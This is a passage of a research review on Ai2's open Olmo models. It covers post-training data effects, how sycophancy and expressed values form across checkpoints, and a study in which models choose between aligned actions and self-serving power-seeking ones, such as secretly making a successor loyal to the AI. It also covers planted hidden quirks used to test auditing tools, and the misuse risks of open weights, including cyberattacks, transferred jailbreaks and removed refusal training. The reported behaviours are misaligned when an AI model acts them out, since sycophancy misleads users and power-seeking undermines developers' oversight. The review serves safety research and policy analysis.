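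The stage of training probably matters as well. DPO starts with a model that is already an assistant, and each pair labels one of two answers as better. SFT turns a text predictor into an assistant, so many habits change together, and any example of a good answer may contribute to all of them. The results on bold text give a rough comparison. Bhalla and colleagues brought its use back to about the SFT level by filtering the DPO data or by reward shaping, while Rosser and Lee could not reduce it by editing the SFT data. But the two groups also used different base models and techniques, so the stage may not be the only reason their results differ.

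It cannot be the whole explanation, because filtering has worked on ordinary fine-tuning data too. Kowal and colleagues (*Concept Influence*, 2026) post-trained a Qwen model on the 5% of a dataset that their method rated safest. The model followed instructions as well as one trained on all of the data, and scored much lower on a measure of "evil" behavior. But they discarded 95% of the examples, while Rosser and Lee discarded at most a quarter, which may not be enough if many examples across the dataset each contribute a little to a behavior.

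Rosser and Lee's experiment also had weaknesses that could hide a real effect. Their fine-tuned model gave a usable answer only 49% of the time, compared with 14.5% for the midtrained checkpoint and 98% for Ai2's finished version. Part of the change they were trying to undo was therefore the model learning to answer questions, and no filter aimed at political lean or bold text would remove that. Someone would have to repeat the experiment with full SFT to know how far the result extends.

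Developers should check preference data for pairs that reward harmful compliance, since removing a few percent of them helps a lot and has few drawbacks. They should not expect deleting examples to work as well for changing a model's general manner.

### Which of Ai2's files each study needed

| Study | What the researchers used |
|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | The complete text of pretraining, midtraining and post-training |
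| Xiao and Aranguri | The SFT and DPO versions of OLMo 2 7B, the preference pairs, the DPO recipe |
| Bhalla and colleagues | Dolci's SFT and preference data, the training recipes, Ai2's evaluation software, the SFT versions of Olmo 3 7B, Olmo 3.1 32B and Tülu 3 70B |
| Rosser and Lee | The pretrained and midtrained checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, its SFT data, the finished Think SFT model |

Open weights alone would not have been enough for any of these studies. Leon Bergen, a main contributor to the second Goodfire study, told Ai2 that with Olmo "we didn't have to guess which parts of the pipeline contributed" to an effect. The researchers could change one part and compare the result with Ai2's official checkpoints.

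But neither Goodfire study used the pretraining data, which is the largest and most expensive part of what Ai2 publishes. Two of the four models in the second study were built on Llama, whose pretraining data is secret. A company could make this kind of research possible by releasing only its post-training data and the model files from before and after each post-training stage.

The failed experiments provide most of the case for releasing more than the SFT data. If a behavior persists through every change to that data, it probably comes from an earlier training stage. Rosser and Lee could suspect midtraining because Ai2 had published the data used in it, and they could test the idea because Ai2 had also published a checkpoint from before that stage. With a typical open-weight model, they would have known only that filtering did not work.

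## Watching sycophancy and values form during training

The training examples behind a behavior are hard to find, but checkpoints often make it easier to find the stage at which it appeared. Two 2026 studies used Olmo 3's checkpoints this way, one to study sycophancy and the other to study the values a model expresses. A third applied Olmo 3's post-training to new models trained on different amounts of text about good or bad AI. A fourth planted faults in OLMo 2 at different points in training to see how easily researchers could find them. The stage that matters most depends on the behavior.

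### When Olmo starts giving in to users

Sycophancy is changing an answer to suit the user when the user has offered no new evidence. For example, an assistant might advise someone to see a doctor about a mole, then agree that it is harmless once the user confidently says so. Researchers usually blame post-training, which can reward agreement. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested this explanation on 741 checkpoints from 30 lines of models, including several of Ai2's. Of these checkpoints, 504 came from pretraining.

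Huang and Cai wrote the assistant's first answer themselves because the checkpoints would otherwise have given different ones. In one trial, someone has put peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy, and the user asks whether this was morally wrong or acceptable. The transcript already contains the assistant's verdict, such as "wrong". The user then expresses confidence that it was acceptable and asks for a final verdict. Huang and Cai compared the probabilities that the model gave to the two words. They ran each of 240 moral scenarios twice, once with each verdict as the first answer, so that a model's existing preference for one verdict would not be mistaken for firmness or weakness under pressure.

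Models also change a planted verdict when nobody has challenged it. Huang and Cai therefore ran a control in which the user only remarks on having looked at the question again that evening. Their measure, which they call capitulation, is

capitulation = P(verdict changes after disagreement) − P(verdict changes after the neutral remark)

averaged over the accounts and both planted verdicts. At the end of Olmo 3 7B's main pretraining stage, the model changed the verdict 46% of the time after the neutral remark and about 70% of the time after disagreement, so its capitulation was 0.24.

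Two thousand steps into midtraining, it was 0.59. The most likely explanation is the instruction data in the midtraining mix, which may have taught Olmo to treat a user's words as something to follow. But Ai2 changed other parts of the data at the same time, and Huang and Cai do not claim to have isolated the cause. They could see this rise only when they formatted the conversation with plain "User" and "Assistant" labels, because the early checkpoints failed a comprehension check in Olmo's usual chat format.

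Sycophancy developed differently in other model families. In the Swiss model Apertus, capitulation was only 0.10 after pretraining and rose to 0.27 with SFT. K2-Horizon, another open model, already gave in to users at its first published checkpoint. In most of the 30 lines, sycophancy was present before post-training, which then raised or lowered it modestly. In Olmo 3 7B, post-training lowered capitulation for the Instruct version and raised it for the Think version, each by about 0.15 or less. Preference training may well make a particular model more sycophantic, but it did not create sycophancy in most of these models.

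Huang and Cai needed Ai2's midtraining checkpoints to get this result. With only the base and finished models, they would have known that the habit came before post-training, but not that most of it appeared within 2,000 steps.

### Which questions Olmo gives in on

Two models with the same average can give in to disagreement on different questions. Hermes-3 and Meta's chat model both started from the Llama 3.1 8B base. On the peanut account, disagreement raised the chance of a changed verdict from 12% to 94% for Hermes-3, but only from 49% to 60% for Meta's model.

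Huang and Cai call the record of how much a model yields on each question its item map. They wanted to know how early in training the finished model's map takes shape. A simple correlation between two checkpoints' maps would mislead, because some verdicts are easy to dislodge even without pressure, and the two maps could agree on those alone. They therefore made two predictions of the finished model's map. The first used only the earlier checkpoint's answers without pressure, and the second also used its map. They fitted both on some of the questions and tested them on the rest. The result is a held-out partial R²:

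*I* = 1 − (squared error with the map) / (squared error without it)

If the first prediction leaves an error of 100 and the second an error of 47, *I* is 0.53. A value of 1 means that the earlier map removes all the remaining error, and 0 means that it adds nothing. For Olmo 3 7B, the results were as follows:

| Map used for the prediction | Finished Instruct model | Finished Think model |
|---|---|---|
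| Base model | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| The model's own SFT version | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| The model's own DPO version | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Best other finished model from the same base | 0.10 | 0.08 |

Pretraining determines very little about which questions Olmo will give in on. SFT sets nearly all of the pattern for the Think model and about half of it for the Instruct model, and DPO sets most of the rest. When measured in probabilities instead of log-odds, the two DPO figures fall to 0.76 and 0.71, still far above the base model's. A second set of 240 factual claims gave similar results.

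The RL Zero models, which skip SFT and DPO, kept more of the base's pattern, with *I* for the base ranging from 0.33 to 0.94 across the five models. The finished models' pattern does not seem to be hidden inside the base. When Huang and Cai added readings of the base's activations to their predictions for the finished 7B models, *I* rose by only 0.07.

This matters when choosing which questions to test. Huang and Cai took the 20% of questions on which the DPO version of Tülu 3 70B yielded most, and 90% of them were also in the finished model's top 20%. When they chose the questions using another chat model with the same Llama base, the overlap was 50%, compared with 20% for random guessing. Many companies build assistants on the same few open-weight bases, and a sycophancy test of one assistant is a poor guide to where another with the same base will fail.

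The test is narrow, though. It uses short English texts with only two possible verdicts, and the Think models had to answer without their usual reasoning. It also counts any change of verdict as yielding, even if the planted verdict was wrong and the user corrected it. So it measures how easily a user can change the model's verdict, which is only part of whether the model gives good advice.

### How Olmo's expressed values shift

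Sycophancy is one of many traits that a developer might want to follow through training. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* (2026) examines 265 "values", which are considerations, such as playfulness or sensitivity to mental health, that influence how a model answers questions with no single correct answer. The paper tests five successive versions of Olmo 3 7B: the base model, the Think SFT model, the Instruct SFT model that Ai2 trained from it, the DPO model and the finished Instruct model.

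The test has 43,960 queries, each of which brings two values into conflict. For every query, Claude 4 Opus had written 14 sample answers that range from strongly opposing each value to strongly favoring it. A judge model used these to place Olmo's answer on a scale from 0 to 6 for both values, and the value with the higher position won. The team then turned the wins and losses into scores with a Bradley–Terry model, which people also use to rank chess players:

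P(value *i* beats value *j*) = σ(*s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ)

Here σ is the same function as in the DPO loss. Two values with equal scores each win half the time, and a value that scores 1 point higher than another has a 73% chance of winning. The scores rank all 265 values at each stage.

The ranking of values changed most during Instruct SFT and DPO. After SFT, Olmo put more weight on values such as age-appropriateness and care for people with trauma. After DPO, these values fell again, and others, such as luxury, goal orientation and sexual freedom, rose. In one case, the DPO version had learned to validate a user's psychotic beliefs. Reinforcement learning changed the ranking very little. The team suggests this is because its rewards were all verifiable, but Olmo 3's reinforcement learning also includes general chat, so that can't be the full explanation.

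Much of the shift may be a change in how often Olmo refuses. For some values, nearly all the sample answers that favor them most strongly are refusals. For example, the answer that shows the most respect for intellectual property may be a refusal to copy a text. A model that refuses more will therefore appear to value intellectual property more, whatever its reasons for refusing. The team found that the rankings of Claude models have a strong positive correlation with refusal, while those of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 have a strong negative one.

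The team built a second test from queries that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not refuse and sample answers that contained no refusals. On this test, the changes in Olmo and the other models were still related to how closely each value was tied to refusal on the first test, though less strongly. Something broader than refusal therefore seems to have changed too, perhaps general caution.

### Predicting the shift from the data

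The team also tried to predict these changes before any training. For each preference pair, they subtracted the activations of the rejected answer from those of the chosen one, as the Goodfire researchers had done. They then measured how far the average difference pointed towards each value and ranked the values accordingly. To compare this ranking with the actual changes, they used Spearman's correlation:

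ρ = 1 − 6 Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *n* is the number of values and *d* is the difference between a value's predicted rank and its actual rank. If the prediction for four values swaps the middle two, Σ*d*² is 2 and ρ is 0.8. A perfect ranking gives 1, and an unrelated one gives about 0.

In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, a shorter account of the work, Sun, Conmy and Engels report a ρ of 0.741 for Olmo's DPO stage. That is high for a method that involves no training, but they conclude that the method was probably detecting only that Olmo would refuse less. Knowing that alone would be enough to put most of the values in roughly the right order. The longer study calls its prediction results "somewhat inconclusive".

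The method's failure on HH-Harmless is more informative than that correlation. HH-Harmless is an older preference dataset in which the chosen answer is generally the safer of the two. The team trained Olmo's SFT model on it, and the model became less safe, although the method had predicted the opposite. The chosen answers were better than the rejected ones but much worse than what Olmo would have written. A developer therefore can't tell whether a dataset is safe just by checking that the better answer was chosen, and also has to compare the chosen answers with the model's own.

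The method worked almost as well on a random 1% of a dataset as on all of it. The influence on a model's values must therefore be spread thinly over many examples, which may be why deleting the most suspicious ones had so little effect in Rosser and Lee's work.

These experiments needed Olmo's weights from every training stage and the data Ai2 used to train from one stage to the next. With a closed model, the team could have ranked only the final version's values.

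### Text about AI in the pretraining data

Neither study changed what Olmo read during pretraining. The web contains a great deal of fiction and commentary about AI systems that deceive people or seize power, and a model could learn from this how an AI is expected to act. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this idea by training new models of 6.9 billion weights, each on 500 billion tokens of web text and another 50 billion in midtraining. The models differed only in what they read about AI:

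- The unfiltered model read ordinary web text.
- The filtered model read the same text without most discussion of AI. A blocklist flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data for removal.
- The "misaligned" model read ordinary text plus about 1% of synthetic documents in which AI systems behave badly.
- The "aligned" model read ordinary text plus about 1% of documents in which AI systems face the same temptations and behave well.

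Each test question describes a situation and offers two actions, one of which serves the AI's own power or survival. In one question, the AI is designing its successor and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. Tice and colleagues wrote synthetic documents for 2,671 of these situations and held back another 1,503.

All four models then went through most of Olmo 3's Instruct post-training, with SFT and DPO on the Dolci data but no reinforcement learning. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action, in percent. The finished models received the instruction "You are an AI assistant", which is close to the wording in the base models' questions.

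| Pretraining text | Base model | After post-training | Base model, held-out questions | After post-training, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7 | 41.0 | 39.6 | 38.8 |
| Filtered | 30.9 | 31.4 | 21.7 | 25.7 |
| Misaligned AI added | 50.8 | 26.8 | 40.1 | 19.1 |
| Aligned AI added | 9.2 | 12.4 | 6 | 9.6 |

The documents about well-behaved AI had by far the largest effect, which extended to questions they did not cover. Most of the effect remained after post-training. When given a longer instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the finished models chose the misaligned action 33.5%, 27.7%, 20.9% and 9.3% of the time, in the same order as the table.

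Dolci barely changed these choices in the unfiltered model and made the aligned model slightly worse. Tice and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch, because Dolci's safety examples teach a model to refuse dangerous or toxic requests, while their own questions are about deception and seeking power. Ai2's account of what safety research should cover has the same gap.

The misaligned model was trained on the most text about bad AI, yet after post-training it behaved better than the unfiltered and filtered models. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make the behavior easier to train away. The timing seems to matter a great deal. When they added the bad examples only in the last billion tokens of base training, the model chose the misaligned action 73.5% of the time before post-training and 47.5% after it.

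Adding good examples late in training also worked. Including about 500 million tokens of them in the last billion tokens cut the base model's rate to 0.9%, which rose to 14.4% after post-training. This is close to the 12.4% for the model trained on ten times as many tokens of good examples, spread throughout its training. A developer could therefore try the method on an existing base model without training a new one from scratch.

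There are several reasons for caution. A model choosing at random would pick the misaligned action 50% of the time, so the unfiltered model's 44.7% may reflect weak understanding as much as a tendency toward misalignment. Tice and colleagues also trained each model only once, and choosing between two written options is much easier than avoiding misaligned actions during a long task. Ai2's own Olmo 3 7B chose the misaligned action only 13.6% of the time without any special documents. It was trained on over ten times as much text and also went through reinforcement learning, so better general training might provide much of the same benefit.

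Tice and colleagues took their web text from DCLM, another open dataset, and did not start from an Olmo base model. They relied on Ai2 mainly for Dolci and its recipe, which let them give all four models the same modern post-training. They also used Olmo 3 models to generate some of the synthetic documents. Each model cost about $35,000 to train, so a small research group could afford this kind of experiment.

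### Faults planted on purpose

Researchers need known faults to test tools for inspecting models, so they often train a model to have a particular fault and then check whether a tool can find it. Such a model is called a model organism, after the flies and mice that biologists study in place of people. Researchers usually make one by fine-tuning a finished assistant on a small dataset about the fault. Like planted training examples, these faults may be easier to find than ones that arise in ordinary training.

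Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues compared the two situations in OLMo 2 1B in *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026). They gave the model one of three harmless quirks: believing eight false facts about baking cakes, favoring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military conversations. For the realistic version, they rewrote or added pairs in Ai2's preference data, at most 2.5% of the 378,301 total, and repeated DPO from the SFT checkpoint. They built six other versions of each quirk by training the finished model further with different methods and data. They also made a parallel set from Google's Gemma 3 1B.

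A quirk is easier to find if the model shows it more often, so the team adjusted the training until the versions showed it about equally often. The realistic OLMo versions expressed the cake facts in 30.6% of relevant answers, the Italian preference in 11.5% and the submarines in 80.5%. Nearly all the other versions were within six percentage points of these rates.

The team then tried four inspection tools. An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Steering exaggerates the difference between the altered model and an earlier version, to see if the quirk shows up in unrelated answers. The other two, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens, translate activations into words.

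On average, the activation oracle identified the quirk in 41.1% of attempts on the directly trained models, but in only 10.8% on the realistic ones. With both the oracle and steering, the realistic version was the hardest or second hardest to read for almost every quirk. There were exceptions with other tools, such as the logit lens on the Italian preference. The ranking of the remaining methods varied by quirk and between OLMo and Gemma.

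These tools compare the altered model with the version it came from. In the realistic case, the difference between the two presumably includes everything else the model learned from DPO, which would help to hide the quirk. A company looking for an accidental fault would face the same problem. Mixing in unrelated data did not reproduce the effect. In eight comparisons with OLMo, adding an equal amount of ordinary data made the quirk harder for the oracle to find in two, easier in two and little different in four.

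Many safety tests depend on models that were deliberately given a hidden fault after training. Even if an auditing tool finds the fault in most of these models, its developer has little reason to expect it to find accidental faults as often. A clean result from such a tool is therefore weak evidence that a model has no hidden faults. Szablewski and colleagues recommend that test designers build each fault in several ways, match how often the resulting models show it, and report that rate.

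They also found a way to make difficult test cases with fewer resources, by distillation, which here meant training a fresh model on the outputs of one that already had the quirk. When the first model had learned its quirk through DPO after its normal training, the oracle succeeded on the distilled model only 6.0% of the time. The method requires no access to the original training data, so researchers could use it with open-weight models. But the team could judge how realistic these cases were only by comparing them with quirks planted in the original preference data, which required all of that data, the training recipe and the SFT checkpoint.

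The models were tiny and the quirks harmless, so the exact percentages may not carry over to deception in a larger model. Researchers can also sometimes find real faults, as Goodfire did with OLMo 2, though its researchers already knew which behavior to look for.

### Which stage matters most

In these studies, a behavior usually changed at the training stage whose data dealt with it. Dolci's preference pairs often include a refusal and a compliant answer, and DPO changed how readily Olmo refused. The pairs contain little about AI systems escaping control, and Olmo's habits from pretraining mostly survived in that area. Sycophancy fits this pattern less well. Olmo began giving in to users during midtraining, but nobody has shown that the data added at that stage contained many arguments with users. A model can also pick up a habit as part of learning to act like an assistant.

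*Value Drifts* (2025) and the study of Olmo's values could easily both be correct, though their results seem to conflict. *Value Drifts* followed Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models through post-training and found that SFT largely sets a model's values and preference training rarely changes them. It measured the stance a model takes on subjects such as immigration, whereas Olmo's shift during DPO was mostly about refusal. Two answers in a preference pair may differ in helpfulness or willingness to comply while taking much the same view of immigration, so DPO would have little effect on that view.

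The effect of reinforcement learning varied between models. It had little effect on the values of Olmo 3 7B, or on which questions the model gave in on. In OLMo 2 32B, however, most of the pattern in which questions the model gave in on formed during reinforcement learning, and Ai2's long extra reinforcement learning run for Olmo 3.1 Think greatly changed how often that model refused. This stage will probably matter more for developers who rely on it more heavily than Ai2 did for its 7B models.

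The best time for a developer to intervene therefore depends on the behavior. Tests of refusal and sycophancy are most useful after DPO, when the pattern is nearly final and repeating one stage still takes little compute. A developer worried that a model will put its own survival ahead of its developers' instructions should act before post-training, or add examples of that problem to the post-training data, which Ai2 has not done on any scale.

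## Whether releasing Olmo adds risk

Everything Ai2 publishes for researchers is also available to people who want to misuse it. Ai2 defended the first OLMo partly by pointing out that comparable models were already free to download. This argument concerns marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other sources make possible. The current Olmo models probably add very little marginal risk, because anyone can download much stronger ones. The argument is weaker for the training data and recipes, where Ai2 is among the leaders. Ai2 would also have to make the argument again for a stronger Olmo.

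### How to assess marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, propose six steps for assessing the marginal risk of a particular kind of misuse:

1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are, what resources they have and how they would use the model.
2. Establish how much of this misuse would happen without open models.
3. Establish how society already defends against it.
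4. Look for evidence that open models make it worse.
5. Consider how easily new defences could deal with the increase.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The 25 authors include people from Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, which release or host open models, so the group was not neutral. They use "open" to mean only that anyone can download the weights, and their examples include both OLMo and models whose training data is secret.

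Kapoor and colleagues assessed two threats as they stood in early 2024. One was the automated search for software flaws. They judged the marginal risk to be low because attackers already had tools for this, the team knew of no case in which criminals had succeeded at it with an open model, and defenders could also use the models to find the flaws first.

They reached the opposite conclusion about fake sexual images of real people. Photo-editing software had long made such images possible, but someone could adapt an open image model to a particular victim and pass it on to people with no technical skill. Many of these models run on a phone or laptop, so stopping their spread is not feasible. Small models can evidently cause serious harm, so Olmo's modest size is not enough to show that it is safe.

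Whether releasing Olmo adds risk depends heavily on what the release is compared with. Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies from early 2024 which found that language models did not significantly improve access to the information needed for a biological attack, compared with the internet. An open release would usually look riskier when compared with API access to the same model, but how much riskier depends on how well the API's safeguards work.

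Kapoor and colleagues applied their steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of the assessments incomplete. They stress that this does not make those studies wrong, only insufficient as evidence of marginal risk. Their own method cannot weigh the benefits of a release against its risks, so it does not settle whether a developer should publish. It also covers only known kinds of deliberate misuse, and the team chose not to consider AI takeover scenarios.

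### A cyberattack with Olmo's help

Cyberattacks are a good test of whether releasing Olmo adds risk because the threat has changed so much since 2024. Suppose a small criminal group wants to break into companies' networks. It can't train its own model, but it can rent chips and run one it has downloaded. The group could use Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, Ai2's newest reasoning model, to find and exploit flaws in the companies' software.

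Without Olmo, the group would still have several stronger models to choose from. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, describes tests of models on a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, kept pace with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps and then stalled. AISI put the cost of a full-length run at about $46. The network had no active defenders, so a well-protected company would be a harder target.

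Newer open-weight models can do more. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the fixes. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) described results on three new simulated networks with stronger security. Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, did about as well as a leading closed model from June, and neither completed the hardest network.

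Companies use several layers of protection, so that one flaw does not expose everything, and they try to fix flaws before attackers can use them. Lee's result shows that attackers with an open-weight model can now sometimes use a flaw before it is fixed, but this was already possible without Olmo.

There is little direct evidence about how much Olmo could help attackers, because Ai2's safety tests don't include practical hacking. The closest test is WMDP, the multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, on which Olmo 3.1 Think got fewer answers right than the older Qwen 3 32B, so a group that needed a small model to run on its own machines would probably still do better with Qwen. Any new defence against attacks with Kimi or GLM should also work against attacks with Olmo.

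So Olmo 3.1 adds almost nothing to what this group can already do, assuming the group would choose one of the strongest models available and Olmo has no unusual hacking ability that a multiple-choice test would miss. Both assumptions are reasonable, though Ai2 could check the second by testing Olmo on a simulated network. The conclusion would not apply to a much stronger Olmo, or to a threat where the stronger open models are no help.

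### What governments have concluded

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, considered marginal risk in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (July 2024). President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had called for a report on models whose weights anyone can download. NTIA named Ai2 among the developers of such models in both its February 2024 request for public comments and the final report.

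NTIA received 332 comments. It quotes 17 commenters on the marginal-risk approach, including Meta, Microsoft and Mozilla, but not Ai2. If Ai2 submitted a comment, it did not attract much attention. That is a pity, because most of the debate was about weights, and Ai2 could have explained what researchers gain from training data and checkpoints, and whether these create risks of their own.

NTIA counts a risk as marginal only if it meets three conditions. The risk must be greater than if the developer kept the same model's weights private. It must also be greater than the risk from other technologies, such as search engines, and from AI models outside the executive order's definition. Finally, it must exceed the risk from models whose weights are already public. The cyberattack example fails this last condition because Olmo is weaker than several models the attackers already have.

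The executive order's definition also left out most of Ai2's models. It covered models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health. The largest OLMo at the time had seven billion parameters. Olmo 3 32B would meet the size requirement but probably not the performance requirement. NTIA recognized that size is a poor measure, since newer small models can match older large ones.

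NTIA concluded that the evidence was too weak either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It advised the government to monitor the risks and be ready to act. For each risk, officials would choose warning signs, set thresholds, and prepare possible responses in advance. NTIA gives the example of a model that helps someone build a weapon. If a person with a specialized master's degree could build it using materials from a supplier that faces no legal restrictions, the government should consider restricting either that class of models or the materials. If building it took a specialized doctorate, the government would restrict only the materials.

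NTIA acknowledges that monitoring may turn up the evidence for keeping a model's weights private only after the developer has released them. It therefore wanted officials to study the best closed models, since open ones were likely to reach the same abilities within months or years. It called this delay the "policymaking runway".

US policy has since moved further towards promoting open models. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 has a section encouraging open-source and open-weight AI, according to the Open Source Initiative's *White House releases AI Action Plan, includes Open Source*. Ai2 had asked for something similar that March, in a submission whose published summary does not discuss marginal risk. The European Union's AI Act also exempts open models from some obligations, as Kapoor and colleagues note.

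Britain's AISI is more worried. It says that releasing the weights of a highly cyber-capable model creates a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". It advises companies to strengthen their defences and suggests that developers combine several safeguards, none of which is sufficient alone, but it does not call for a ban. AISI also values open weights for research, and some of its Model Transparency team's work requires them.

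### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Researchers usually measure the lag by finding the earliest closed model that did as well as today's best open-weight one, and then comparing release dates. In 2024, commenters gave NTIA estimates ranging from six months to a year and a half. Most recent estimates are shorter:

- Epoch AI, a research group, found that the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months in general ability since January 2026. It used an index that combines many benchmarks.
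- AISI estimated a lag of 4 to 7 months in cyber ability in July 2026, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.
- Epoch AI's Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, gave that figure in October 2026 for GLM-5.3.
- Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated on December 3 that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

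These figures come from different tests, so the higher cyber estimate in October does not mean that the lag had grown since July. AISI's estimate combines two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, ranging in difficulty from technically trained beginner to expert, GLM-5.2 was about four months behind. On the simulated networks it was closer to seven months behind, but AISI considers that weaker evidence because it had fewer networks than tasks. AISI also made no special effort to maximize the open-weight models' performance, so their lag may be slightly shorter than it estimated.

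In April 2026, two closed models made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen. AISI warned in July that it could not predict from its estimate whether open-weight models would make the same jump. Kimi K3.1 Pro has since reached the level of a closed model from June, and AISI concludes that the lag between open-weight and closed models has broadly held.

A short lag gives defenders only a few months to prepare before attackers can download models with similar abilities. But it also reduces the marginal risk of releasing Olmo, because a weaker model adds less risk when better ones can already be downloaded. Ai2's releases therefore look safest by this measure when open-weight models as a whole are most dangerous, which is a reason not to treat low marginal risk as evidence that openness is safe in general.

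### The case against releasing weights

Most of the prominent critics write about open weights in general and are concerned with models more dangerous than Olmo. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) examine the risks and benefits of release, and other ways to pursue its goals, in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. The Center for AI Policy recommends keeping the weights of "high-risk" models from becoming widely available in its *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's response to the same consultation (2024) focuses on powerful autonomous systems and the danger that people will lose control of them, a subject that Kapoor and colleagues left out.

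Critics' most basic objection to releasing weights is that nobody can recall them, so a developer that underestimates a model's risks can't undo the mistake. A company that runs its own model can watch for misuse and cut people off. OpenAI told NTIA that it had worked with Microsoft to disrupt state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, and that this would have been impossible if the hackers had been running the models on their own hardware.

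This is a strong argument against releasing a model that would be among the most dangerous available. It is weaker for Olmo, because a hacker who lost access to Olmo could switch to Kimi. Monitoring is also less reliable than it sounds because, as Kapoor and colleagues point out, the developer has to tell whether a request to find flaws in a program comes from a criminal or from the person responsible for fixing it. Still, the objection shows that a developer should look for dangerous abilities before release, since afterwards the only remedy is to defend against them.

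People can also undo refusal training by training the model further. Closed models can be jailbroken too, and sometimes retrained through an API, but their developers can filter the training data users submit and improve safeguards that fail. In AISI's tests, the safeguards of recent open-weight models provided little protection. Someone using Olmo would not even have to undo the refusal training, because Ai2 also publishes the base model, which has had little of it. Anyone assessing the risk of deliberate misuse should therefore ignore Olmo's refusal rates and consider only its knowledge and capabilities.

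Open weights can also help people attack other models. NTIA cites Seger and colleagues' example of a jailbreak that worked on Meta's open-weight Llama 2 and then on the closed models GPT-4 and Claude. Olmo could conceivably be used the same way, but so could any other open-weight model. Defenders also benefit because they can study such attacks without waiting for someone to try them on a commercial product.

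A subtler objection is that judging each release by its marginal risk lets danger build up in small steps. Suppose ten developers in turn each release a model 5% more useful to attackers than the best one already available. Each developer can truthfully say that its own release adds little, because the earlier releases count as part of the baseline. But after ten releases, the best available model is 63% more useful to attackers than the best one at the start (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). NTIA warns against this reasoning, saying that the existence of other unsafe models does not make it wise to distribute another.

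The objection applies mainly to developers of the strongest downloadable models. Releasing models weaker than the best one already available does not raise the baseline, however many are released. Moonshot and Z.ai therefore bear much more responsibility on this point than Ai2. But Ai2 has said that it wants fully open models to be competitive, and if it ever made the strongest downloadable model, it could no longer argue that others had already released stronger ones. It would need to decide beforehand which abilities would be too dangerous to publish, and none of its main policy documents sets such a limit.

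The last objection fits Ai2 best. Published recipes help other developers build stronger models, including developers who care little about safety. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told NTIA that leading Chinese laboratories had used the architecture and training process of Meta's Llama models to train their own. Meta had published much less than Ai2 does. One factor NTIA suggests for deciding which models to monitor is how difficult it would be to reproduce their training data, and anyone can download Olmo's. Ai2 promotes its releases as a way for other laboratories to skip expensive exploratory work, but it can't limit that benefit to laboratories it approves of.

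Publishing Olmo's training recipe matters less if other developers already have better ones. The leading companies presumably do, as do the Chinese developers whose open-weight models outperform Olmo. In post-training, Ai2 has probably learned more from the Chinese developers so far than they have from Ai2, since Olmo 3 was trained on answers from DeepSeek R1 and Qwen. Universities, small companies and others who could not otherwise train a good model probably gain the most. They would still need a lot of computing power, and their model would be about as capable as Olmo. The risk would be greater if Ai2 published a new method that made training much more efficient, because a well-funded developer could apply it on a far larger scale.

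Some people who have argued for openness have also shown signs of doubt. Nathan Lambert co-wrote Ai2's 2025 submission to the White House, as he says in Interconnects' *The White House's plan for open models & AI research*. In October 2026, after a wave of serious software vulnerabilities that became known as "Black October", he asked in the title of Lambert (2026), *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* He wrote that the cyber risks of AI models began to materialize that month. He also thought that the heavy workload of the people responding to the incidents looked like a sign that the system was working.

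### What the data, code and checkpoints add

NTIA and Kapoor et al. both assess the release of weights. A fully open release raises further issues, mostly about the training data.

**Privacy.** Language models sometimes memorize personal details from their training data and repeat them, as NTIA notes. Someone with only the weights has to extract these details from the model and cannot be sure they are real, while someone with Dolma can search the text itself. Most of that text comes from web pages that were public when Common Crawl collected them, so the added risk is usually small. It is larger for people who have since deleted what they wrote, because Ai2 cannot remove a page from copies that others have downloaded. Ai2 removed some documents containing private information, but no filter will catch everything in trillions of tokens.

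Publishing Dolma also lets people find out whether it contains their details and ask for changes in the next version. People whose details are in a secret dataset face a similar risk that a model trained on it will repeat them, but have no way to check.

**Copyright.** When NTIA wrote its report, the US Copyright Office was examining the legal questions that AI raises, including how fair use applies to training on copyrighted works without permission. Ai2 is more exposed to copyright claims than a developer that keeps its data secret, because Ai2 also distributes copies of the texts. Its open-data licence cannot give away rights that belong to the original writers, and publishing the data makes it easy for them to prove that Ai2 used their work. The danger is mainly to writers' income and to Ai2 itself, and has little to do with attacks or accidents. But it affects safety research indirectly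 by giving other developers a good reason not to publish their data.

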